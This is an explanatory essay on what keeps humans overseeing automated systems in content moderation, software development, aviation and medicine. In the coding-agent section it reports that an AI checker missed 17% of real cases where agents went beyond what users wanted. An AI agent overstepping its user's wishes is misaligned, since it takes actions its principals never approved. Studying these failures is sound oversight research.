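Meta's plan for product reviews included an exception for the EU that could help separate the effect of law from the effect of competition. According to an internal announcement seen by NPR, Meta would keep decisions and oversight for products and user data in the EU with its European headquarters in Ireland. The company has the same owners, apps and technology on both sides of the Atlantic. If people kept reviewing products for Europeans while software took over for everyone else, European law would be the obvious explanation.

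The Digital Services Act gives Meta reasons to be more careful in Europe. The largest platforms must assess risks to society every year, and again before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also employ compliance officers who are independent of the teams that run the service.

However, the announcement doesn't say whether people will make the decisions, only where they will be made. The Irish office could use the same questionnaire and software. The documents describe a plan, and no later evidence shows how many European reviews people carried out. Platform law is also not the only difference between Europe and the United States. Allyn and Bond describe Meta's changes alongside Mark Zuckerberg's efforts to win favour with President Trump, and those efforts would affect decisions in California more than in Dublin.

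The comparison also covers only product reviews. Facebook was already making four-fifths of its EU removals automatically in 2025, so European law hasn't kept people in most moderation decisions. According to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), TikTok announced plans in July 2026 to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, most of them in trust and safety. TikTok attributed the cuts to new technology and said it might outsource some of the work. So the Act may protect human review of complaints while leaving companies free to dismiss many of the people who made the original decisions.

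### When YouTube sent its reviewers home

A company usually removes human reviewers when it thinks its software is good enough, so it is hard to learn from these removals what the reviewers contributed. In March 2020, YouTube lost many of its reviewers because the pandemic closed its offices, and it let software remove more videos without human review. The episode is therefore a natural experiment, though it involved an earlier generation of systems than the language models Meta now uses.

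| YouTube, 2020 | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Videos restored after appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Removals almost doubled and successful appeals roughly quadrupled, so YouTube restored about 14 of every 1,000 removed videos in the second quarter, up from 7 in the first. Creators appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, so the increase doesn't seem to come from creators appealing more readily. The true number of mistaken removals was probably higher, because most creators never appealed.

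The missing reviewers account for only part of the increase. YouTube had to choose between removing too much and too little, and it chose to accept lower accuracy for subjects such as violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. People at home during lockdown may also have uploaded different kinds of video. The figures therefore reflect both the loss of reviewers and the stricter software settings, and the two effects can't be separated. The first quarter is also an imperfect baseline because it includes the last two weeks of March.

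YouTube limited the harm by putting extra staff on appeals and by generally not giving creators a strike (a formal warning that can lead to the loss of a channel) when software had removed a video without human review. In September 2020 it said it was bringing back more human moderators because the software had removed too many videos that broke no rules.

No law required YouTube to do this. YouTube earns money from its creators' videos, and creators could complain in public and take their work elsewhere, so a wrongful removal hurt YouTube more than silencing an ordinary user hurts a platform. This is some evidence for the customer explanation. But YouTube's reviewers were absent because of an emergency, and YouTube had never planned to do without them. Their jobs still existed, so bringing them back was easier than rebuilding a disbanded team would have been.

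### Letting a coding agent act alone

Programmers face a similar choice when they use coding agents, software that writes and runs code to complete tasks such as fixing a fault in a website. By default, many agents ask permission before they change a file or run a command, but the user can turn these requests off for some or all actions.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its coding agent Claude Code, found that new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does after one instruction) compared with 5% for new users. As they gain experience, users seem to keep overseeing the agent but shift from reviewing each decision to monitoring its work.

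The comparison has weaknesses. People who go on to use an agent 750 times may have trusted it more from the start. An interruption doesn't prove that the user noticed an error, since people also interrupt to add information. Anthropic sells the agent, so it benefits if people see greater autonomy as a normal result of experience.

Anthropic said in March 2026 that users who kept the approval step approved 93% of its permission requests. They may have clicked without reading, or the approved actions may have been fine. Nobody can tell how well the users were checking without knowing how many of the approved actions were harmful.

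Anthropic cited the figure as a reason to introduce an automatic mode, in which another AI model checks risky actions instead of the user. In Anthropic's own tests, this checker missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. That rate is high for a safeguard, but lower than the 100% that a user who approves everything would miss.

A programmer whose coding agent deletes their files suffers the loss, whereas most of the harm from a social media platform's mistake falls on others. Yet many programmers stop approving each of the agent's steps. A typical mistake does them little harm because version control can usually undo it in seconds, and approving each step takes away much of the time the agent saves. Human checks can therefore disappear even when the person who removes them bears all the harm from errors.

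The same study looked at agents that other companies built with Anthropic's models. People appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the agents' actions, and only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An AI model made these classifications from limited information about how each agent worked. If they are roughly right, most agents were still doing work where mistakes could be corrected late with little added harm.

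### The second reader

At most software companies, a colleague also reviews new code before it joins the shared version of a product. The author submits the code as a "pull request", and the colleague approves it or asks for changes. An agent that works without approval on a programmer's laptop may therefore still face per-decision review before its code reaches customers.

AI has made code review busier. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more pull requests, but each took 91% longer to get through review. These teams may have differed from others in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect from Gwern's argument about speed.

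The extra work of reviewing code can fall on the developers with the least time for it. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues examined open-source projects after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Core developers, who know a project best, reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. The projects kept human review, but their most experienced developers had less time for their own work.

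A team can shorten its code review queue by reading less carefully. In a Sonar survey of more than 1,100 developers, 96% said they didn't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has a commercial interest in that gap. The figures also cover developers' checks on their own work, so a colleague may still catch problems the author didn't look for.

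Contracts give some companies a reason to keep reviewing code. Under the card networks' security standard, businesses that write their own payment software must have it reviewed before release. But the standard accepts automated review, so, like the FTC's order to Meta, it does more to preserve review than to keep humans doing it.

A costly failure may do more to restore human oversight. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon, after a series of outages, had told its junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for changes they made with AI. Amazon disputed how much AI had contributed to the outages, saying that only one of the incidents involved it. If the report is right, Amazon added a human check in a highly competitive business though no rule required it. When its shop stops working, Amazon loses sales, and it can usually trace the fault to a particular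 change within hours.

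## Aviation

Regulators have let airlines remove most of the people who once worked in the cockpit, although people often cite airliners as proof that law keeps humans in charge of automated machines. Around 1950, a long international flight could carry two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Now two pilots fly the aircraft, and one or two more relieve them on the longest routes.

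### From five people to two

Clearer voice radio let pilots talk to the ground themselves, and by the 1970s inertial navigation, which calculates an aircraft's position from its own movements, was replacing navigators. The flight engineer lasted longest. Nick Komons, historian of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), wrote in the agency's staff magazine, FAA's *World* (1981), that safety was only one of the factors that decided who sat in the cockpit's third seat.

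Until 1931, federal rules required only one pilot. When the government proposed requiring a copilot on three-engined airliners, an executive whose flights averaged about seven passengers complained of "an economic absurdity". The government withdrew the proposal but adopted a similar rule a year later.

The four-engined airliners of the 1940s were much more complicated than earlier airliners. The DC-6 had 445 instruments, levers and switches that needed the crew's attention, compared with 188 in the older DC-3, and pilots asked for a flight engineer to share the work. After a series of fatal crashes in 1947, regulators required one on every four-engined airliner over 80,000 pounds. According to Komons, none of the crashes happened because the plane lacked a flight engineer, and the rule did not cover the 73,000-pound DC-4, which had been involved in most of them.

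American Airlines objected that an engineer on the DC-6 would have nothing to do, because he couldn't reach any of the controls from his seat. The regulators replied that he would be an extra pair of eyes. The law required an engineer even though his role as an overseer was close to nominal.

When jets arrived in the late 1950s, the pilots' and flight engineers' unions both claimed the third cockpit seat. To avoid strikes, American Airlines and several other carriers kept the engineer and paid a third pilot to sit behind him with no meaningful duties.

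Regulators later replaced the weight limit with a test of the crew's workload, and manufacturers began to design jets for two pilots. Ten airlines operated 39 such jets in 1965. By the end of 1983, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1989), 227 airlines operated 2,457 of them.

### How the 1981 task force decided

In August 1980 the FAA certified a new jet, the DC-9-80, for a crew of two, but the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, wanted three. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that an agreement with the union averted a walkout in March 1981 and led to a presidential task force. President Reagan gave its three members 120 days to judge the DC-9-80 and the coming generation of jets, including the Boeing 757 and 767. One member came from NASA and one from the Air Force. The chairman, John McLucas, had run the FAA in the 1970s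 and was now reviewing its decision.

For the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) had independent experts analyse the available data, rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights, tried a 767 simulator and held ten days of public hearings. The union argued that two pilots could become overloaded in bad conditions, and that a third crew member could watch for other aircraft or help if a pilot fell ill. It also criticised the FAA for testing the DC-9-80 without ordinary airline pilots. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had removed the third person's work and that a bored engineer could distract the pilots.

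The safety record was important evidence, but the 1980 figures couldn't show whether two-person or three-person crews were safer. Two-person crews flew 42% of scheduled airline departures in the United States that year, and none of the more than four million passenger flights, with either crew size, had a fatal accident. Accident rates had also fallen as two-person jets spread, but McLucas and colleagues warned that one trend hadn't necessarily caused the other. They also noticed that pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to.

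The task force unanimously found that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety didn't justify adding a third. It judged that two could potentially fly the 757 and 767 safely as well. ALPA's leadership accepted the findings. Boeing's 747-400, which entered service in 1989, had no flight engineer, even on very long flights.

The task force could draw on about 15 years of airline experience with jets flown by two-person crews, but nobody has comparable experience of large airliners with one pilot at the controls for hours at a time.

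### One pilot flying, one asleep

On long flights, airlines now carry extra pilots so that two can stay at the controls while another sleeps. Under the current proposal, "extended minimum-crew operations", only two pilots would be on board, and they would take turns sleeping during the cruise. A later step, single-pilot operations, would have one pilot fly the plane from take-off to landing.

Aircraft manufacturers took the idea to the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In 2021 Reuters reported that Airbus was working with the airline Cathay Pacific on a version for the A350, a long-haul jet.

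The main saving would come from removing the third pilot. If a pilot costs an airline $250 an hour, removing one from a 12-hour flight with 300 passengers would save $3,000, or $10 per passenger. But in their study for EASA, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) expect no such saving unless regulators also change the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign that regulators plan to. Someone would also have to pay for new cockpit systems and training.

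### What the European study found

EASA published the study in June 2025. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the research into whether the new arrangement could offer an equivalent level of safety. The researchers first set out how two pilots handle each situation they might meet in flight, from a radio call to an engine fire. They then worked out what would change if one pilot were asleep. They interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots across Europe and ran two simulator experiments, one on fatigue and waking (A320) and one on normal flight and emergencies (A350). In the concept they tested, a pilot would be away from the cockpit for up to 150 minutes.

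Rutten and colleagues looked first at how anyone would notice that the pilot flying had become ill or fallen asleep. In a 1971 simulation, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but a pilot who became ill at a random moment between checks would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

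The companion study *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data for the 1980s. In scheduled airline flying, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and each time the other pilot landed safely. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. The two groups flew different aircraft, but the second pilot clearly contributed to the airlines' better outcomes.

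Fatigue was much more common than sudden illness. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. The other pilot, once woken to help, can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes, an effect known as sleep inertia. In the A350 experiment, most participants struggled to follow a rule that kept the woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask.

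A pilot flying alone also has nobody to check their decisions. In a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only when the second pilot returned. Software could cross-check some predictable tasks, but not every decision. Toilet breaks are also a problem because healthy pilots take one about every two hours, and a pilot flying alone couldn't leave the seat.

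More encouragingly, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest period as without one. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment didn't test the hardest case, in which a fire starts while that pilot is asleep.

The study concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, but it did not show that the proposal was unsafe. Manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of some of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so they couldn't estimate how well those systems would work. European rules already let one pilot nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. Still, manufacturers must demonstrate equivalent safety before the second pilot can be removed.

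EASA accepted the result and will now focus its rulemaking on better technology for two-pilot cockpits. It says a "smart cockpit" could reopen the question if it reduced pilots' workload, monitored their alertness and prevented security threats. The equipment would first have to be shown to improve safety in normal two-pilot flying. EASA places this in the "longer term" and gives no date.

That condition makes the equipment harder to justify financially, because airlines would have to buy it for its safety benefit years before it could let them fly with one fewer pilot. Evidence that an alertness monitor can detect subtle incapacitation should come quickly, since pilots in the survey noticed it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, apparently including cases of severe tiredness. Proving that the monitor can detect sudden collapses would take far longer because they are so rare.

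### The end of the Citation exemptions

The FAA has been waiving the second-pilot requirement on some small business jets for more than 40 years. Several older Cessna Citation models legally need two pilots, although similar models may fly with one. In 1984 the FAA gave Cessna the first exemption to let one pilot fly a two-pilot model. It reasoned that no data specifically showed a loss of safety, that owners would save money, and that the flights would produce data for future rules. It later gave exemptions to training companies, which could then approve individual pilots to fly alone.

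On 28 September 2026, the FAA announced that it would end these exemptions. According to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), a review begun in 2024 had found incomplete records, falsified checks of pilots' skills, and the use of ground-based devices for required flight training. Of 14 exemption holders in one category of training provider, 13 lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended because they had broken the conditions or hadn't answered the agency's questions. The companies also had no continuing contact with the pilots they approved, so a pilot might not know that an exemption had ended.

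The FAA also reviewed 18 years of accidents and found that two-pilot Citations flown by one pilot had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as Cessna jets certified for one pilot. In its notice, the FAA mentions a crash in May 2025 that killed six people and another that December in which the pilot had no qualified copilot. Investigators haven't yet determined the cause of either crash.

The accident figures compare different types of aircraft, all flown by one pilot. They don't show how much safer the older Citations would have been with a second pilot, because the aircraft and the pilots' training may explain part of the difference. AVweb's *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* points out that the FAA also calculated accidents per aircraft instead of per flight hour. If the older jets flew 200 hours a year and the others 100, twice as many accidents per aircraft would mean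 the same rate per hour. If the older jets flew less than the others, the gap per hour would be wider than the FAA's figures show. A better test would compare accidents per hour for the same models flown by one pilot and by two.

Owners' groups asked for a delay of at least 90 days and for the accident data, according to AVweb's *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*. AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reported that in late October FAA head Bryan Bedford conceded that the decision had appeared abrupt but said it rested on years of data. He was open to letting single-pilot flights resume with extra training and modified aircraft if they proved equally safe. AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* said the agency had not announced a policy change or a timetable.

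The decision counts against the idea that regulators only loosen requirements for human oversight. But it was a fairly easy decision to make, because many of those affected fly their own jets and no airline's business depended on the exemption. It also took the FAA four decades to find that companies weren't meeting the conditions meant to make the exemption safe.

### The software the pilots didn't know about

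Competition can weaken oversight in the cockpit without removing a pilot. The Boeing crashes that Hendrycks and colleagues cite both involved a 737 MAX with two pilots aboard, as the law required. The model's new engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. A faulty sensor triggered MCAS on both flights.

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without expensive simulator training. A congressional investigation in 2020 found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. That gave Boeing a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn didn't know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, and they let the company leave it out of the pilots' manual.

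The FAA also relied on Boeing to check much of the company's own work. American law lets the agency delegate certification tasks to a manufacturer's employees, because it lacks the staff and some of the expertise to do them all. Boeing pays the employees who do this work on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 company survey that the investigators obtained, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure.

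Boeing had assumed pilots would react to an unexpected movement of this kind within four seconds. In a simulator, one of its own test pilots took more than ten and called the outcome catastrophic. The Lion Air crew who crashed in October 2018 had even less chance, because nobody had told them the system existed. The same aircraft had developed the same fault on another flight a day earlier, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat reportedly helped that crew work out how to stop it. This is the kind of help the union had in mind in 1981, though one incident can't settle the argument about a third crew member.

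The MAX is good evidence for the claim that competition weakens rules. The two-pilot rule and the certification requirements stayed in force, but commercial pressure affected the people who checked compliance, and through them what pilots knew about their aircraft. After the crashes, the rules became stricter. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months and required simulator training before pilots could fly it again, and Congress tightened control over delegated staff. The crisis cost Boeing around $20 billion, far more than it could have lost on the Southwest discount.

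### What keeps the second pilot

Cargo airlines fly many of the same jets as passenger airlines and have no passengers who might refuse to board, yet they carry at least two pilots. European rules allow one pilot on some propeller aircraft with up to nine passenger seats, and commercial operators do fly them with one. The comparison with airliners is imperfect because these aircraft are simpler and a crash kills fewer people, which is partly why the rule for them is more lenient. Regulation still seems the best explanation for why no large airliner flies with one pilot.

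Passengers dislike the idea of an empty cockpit. In a 2017 survey of about 8,000 people by the bank UBS, 54% said they were unlikely to take a pilotless flight and only 17% said they were likely to. Around half said they wouldn't take one even if the ticket were cheaper. But the survey was about flights with no pilot, while the current proposal keeps two on board. Passengers also can't see into the cockpit, and they kept flying after the flight engineer disappeared from it.

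Airlines also have their own reasons to be careful, since a crash can destroy a valuable aircraft and the public's trust. McLucas and colleagues made this point in 1981, adding that airline executives and their families fly too. In March 2015 a Germanwings copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the plane, killing 150 people. Within days, self-interest led several airlines to require a second crew member in the cockpit whenever a pilot stepped out, some of them before EASA recommended it. EASA relaxed its advice in 2016, and Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the practice in 2017.

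Unions fit none of the three explanations neatly. They have an interest in pilots' jobs, but they also know more than most passengers about what goes wrong in a cockpit. ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* accuses companies of trying to put profit ahead of safety by removing pilots. In 2018 Congress dropped a plan to fund research into single-pilot cargo flights after the union campaigned against it.

Unions have also kept people in the cockpit when no rule required them. The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 for two pilots, but union opposition forced United Airlines to fly it with three people in the cockpit from 1968 until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. If a smart cockpit passes EASA's test, the law alone will no longer protect the second pilot's job, but a union contract might for a few more years.

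## Medicine and health insurance

Health care uses automated systems both to treat patients and to decide which treatments an insurer will pay for. A company that prescribes the wrong drug may have to pay for the harm, so a doctor who catches the error can save it money. But when a doctor catches an insurer's wrongful refusal to pay for a treatment, the insurer loses money it would have kept unless the patient appealed.

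### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

State and federal law don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it wouldn't intervene. Utah used a regulatory sandbox, which temporarily exempts a company from certain rules so that it can test a product. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented the first such program in the country, in which Doctronic, a telehealth company, would use AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions.

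Patients prove their identity, photograph the pill bottle or its label, and answer questions about side effects, other drugs and changes in their health. The software compares their answers with clinical guidelines, then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 common drugs, including blood thinners, antidepressants and birth control, but no controlled substances or injections. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

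The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025 despite being titled a draft, reduces the doctor's role in prescription renewals in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software sends renewals to the pharmacy and doctors review all of them afterwards. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

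Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* both report that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The agreement sets a looser requirement of 250 patients in total. Its drug list has at least nine classes, so the per-class rule would have required doctors to approve at least 2,250 renewals in advance.

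If doctors found no errors in the first 250 patients' renewals, one per patient, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2% (at 95% confidence). After 1,250 patients without an error, that upper limit would fall to 0.24%. Monthly sampling would then reveal rare mistakes slowly. If the software renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and got two wrong, a 10% sample would have less than a one-in-five chance of including either.

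Before the first phase ends, the state wants evidence of consistent safety as well as 250 patients. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but doesn't set a pass mark.

Under the agreement, Utah also promises not to enforce certain licensing and conduct rules against clinicians who serve only as a renewal's named prescriber and have no direct contact with the patient. In the later phases, a prescription could therefore reach the pharmacy under the name of a clinician who hadn't seen it, although the pharmacist would know that AI had produced it.

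Patients keep their right to sue. However, Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a critique by health law professor Michelle Mello. It is unclear how the disclaimer would interact with the AI's malpractice insurance after an injury.

Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch. If a doctor's time costs $200 an hour, $4 pays for 72 seconds of it, before any other expense. The company therefore has a strong financial reason to reach the later phases.

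### What the first five months showed

In May 2026 Utah published results from the pilot's first five months:

| What the software did | Share of requests | Reviewing doctors agreed | Reviewing doctors disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 72% | 91% | 9% (wanted more information) |
| Passed the case to a doctor | 28% | 69% | 31% (thought it overly cautious) |

The 9% included cases where the doctor wanted to see lab results first, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Out of every 1,000 requests, the software would therefore have renewed about 65 that the first doctor wasn't ready to approve.

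Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since started an independent review. When a reviewer asked for more information, a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This figure overstates the software's performance, because the second physician apparently saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. A second review of the other 91%, which the first physician had not questioned, would probably have raised some new doubts.

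The two physicians disagreed about roughly two-thirds of the questioned renewals, which suggests that many have no obvious right answer. If so, agreement with one doctor is a weak measure of safety. The reviewers also worked from the information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed a problem it never asked about. The American College of Physicians (2026) similarly argued in a letter to Utah's medical board that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. It also warned that automation bias could affect clinicians who rely on such systems.

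Ordinary prescription renewals aren't always careful either. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction with the patient. The software at least asks its questions every time. A fair trial would compare patient outcomes under both arrangements, but the pilot has not yet done so.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

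Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found many of its referrals too cautious. The state said it was in no rush for that change. How readily the software approves renewals will matter more in the third phase, when doctors will still review every case it refers to them but only a sample of those it approves. They could therefore miss the most dangerous mistake, which is renewing a drug that has started to harm the patient.

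### The medical board's objections

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Mello adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients to come in for other preventive care.

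Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said the company was following the process as designed, with a doctor overseeing every prescription in the first phase (Axios, *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, 2026). State officials refused to suspend the pilot and defended it mainly by pointing to the same oversight, although the pilot was designed to phase it out. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026).

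The board did gain some influence. Officials formed a joint working group with it and removed two drugs from Doctronic's list. According to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, doctors still had to approve every prescription renewal in October 2026, when the agreement's original 12 months were due to end. The first phase has therefore lasted much longer than its 250-patient threshold might suggest.

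Utah has meanwhile let another company go further. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that on 5 October Nolla Health began offering acne treatment to patients with no earlier prescription. Its AI can choose among eight topical drugs. A physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the AI sends them, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after they are sent, and then checks at least 10% each month. This time the company met the licensing board before the launch, and the board chose the physician who oversees the reviews.

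A third company, August AI, will renew prescriptions under waivers of pharmacy, nursing, medical and telehealth rules, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* says August AI's agreement has clearer liability terms and requires outside evaluation, both of which critics had found missing from Doctronic's agreement.

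The pilots partly support the claim that governments compete to loosen rules. Doctronic chose Utah partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox", and the company has talked to regulators in other states. But Utah's officials and hospitals also point to a shortage of clinicians. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), an executive at Intermountain Health, one of the state's largest health systems, said that up to 40% of today's providers may retire by 2035. If unchecked software isn't available, a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine.

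Other states have tightened their rules, notably for therapy. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists there may still use it for paperwork. Nevada passed similar limits that year. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to protect users' data. A general chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy can avoid much of what these rules require, even if its conversations closely resemble therapy.

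### Devices that may decide alone

By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Most help a clinician, for example by outlining a possible tumour or moving an urgent scan to the top of the queue.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first autonomous AI system for diagnosis in the United States. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A staff member in an ordinary doctor's office photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months. No specialist reads the pictures first. The FDA has since authorised two competing systems, EyeArt and AEYE-DS.

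The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 people with diabetes. The software caught 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the rest. If 1,000 people took the test and 100 had more than mild disease, the software would send 87 of those 100 to a specialist, along with about 80 of the others, and miss 13. The specialist would correct the false alarms, but nobody would check the 13 until their next screening. This is tolerable mainly because the disease usually progresses slowly and many patients would otherwise skip their eye examination.

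The need for speed can also justify leaving out the clinician. A person in cardiac arrest can't wait for a doctor, so automated defibrillators determine whether to allow a shock, and some insulin pumps adjust the dose every few minutes.

Approval rules make autonomy more expensive for developers. The FDA authorises a device for a stated use. A company that says its software assists radiologists can often get it authorised by showing that the software resembles an existing product or helps radiologists in a test. To sell the same software as a replacement for radiologists, the company would have to show that it is safe when nobody catches its mistakes. Some advisory software is also entirely exempt from device regulation, as Crootof and colleagues describe.

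Payment rules also discourage autonomy. American insurers traditionally pay a doctor to interpret a test, so a clinic that uses software alone may have nothing to bill for. Autonomous eye screening got its own billing code in 2021, but being able to bill for it didn't quickly make it common. Wu and colleagues (2023) found only about 15,000 claims for it by June 2023 in a large database of American insurance claims.

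Malpractice law gives developers another reason to keep a doctor overseeing their systems, because the doctor will usually share the blame for an error or take most of it. The American Medical Association says developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for their failures, and the maker of LumineticsCore has done so. A company selling advisory software can leave more of that liability with the doctor.

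A software warning can become evidence against a doctor who misses what it flagged. In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), mock jurors considered the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. 50% sided with the patient when AI had also missed the bleed, compared with 73% when AI had flagged it. Radiologists therefore have a reason to look carefully at whatever the software flags, but also a reason to defer to it against their own judgment.

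### Why there are more radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. But in 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, 4% more than in 2024, as Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress*. Radiologists' average income had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016.

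Law explains part of the demand for radiologists. A federal statute requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram in the United States, and Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65, pays for a physician's reading of other scans. But requiring a radiologist doesn't explain why hospitals want so many more of them.

Demand is a better explanation for the growth. An ageing population needs more scans, and faster reading makes it practical to order more. Christensen and colleagues (2025), at the Neiman Health Policy Institute, estimated that the United States had about 37,500 radiologists in 2023 and would have 47,100 by 2055 even without more training places, but they still expected the shortage to continue. Britain, where most radiologists work for the public health service, had 29% fewer consultant radiologists in 2024 than the Royal College of Radiologists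 thought it needed. The shortage is therefore not limited to countries with American law or insurance.

Dhanoa and colleagues (2013) followed radiologists in Vancouver and found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The radiologists also advised other doctors, supervised scans, performed procedures and taught. Software that interpreted every image would still leave radiologists much of their job, though a hospital might then need fewer of them.

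Europe has already let some software report scans alone, which helps separate the effect of the law from the limits of the software. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit won European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested such a tool on 1,529 patients' X-rays from Danish hospitals. At a setting that caught 99% of abnormal images, it could have reported 28% of the normal ones. Even with permission to work alone, it would therefore have replaced the radiologist on only about 8% of all the X-rays.

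Breast screening shows how AI can reduce human checking without removing it. In Sweden's program, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, AI sorted the images by risk, and two radiologists read only the riskiest while one read the rest. This cut the reading workload by 44%. The final results, published in January 2026, showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. Because radiologists are in short supply, such reductions are more likely to shorten queues than to eliminate jobs.

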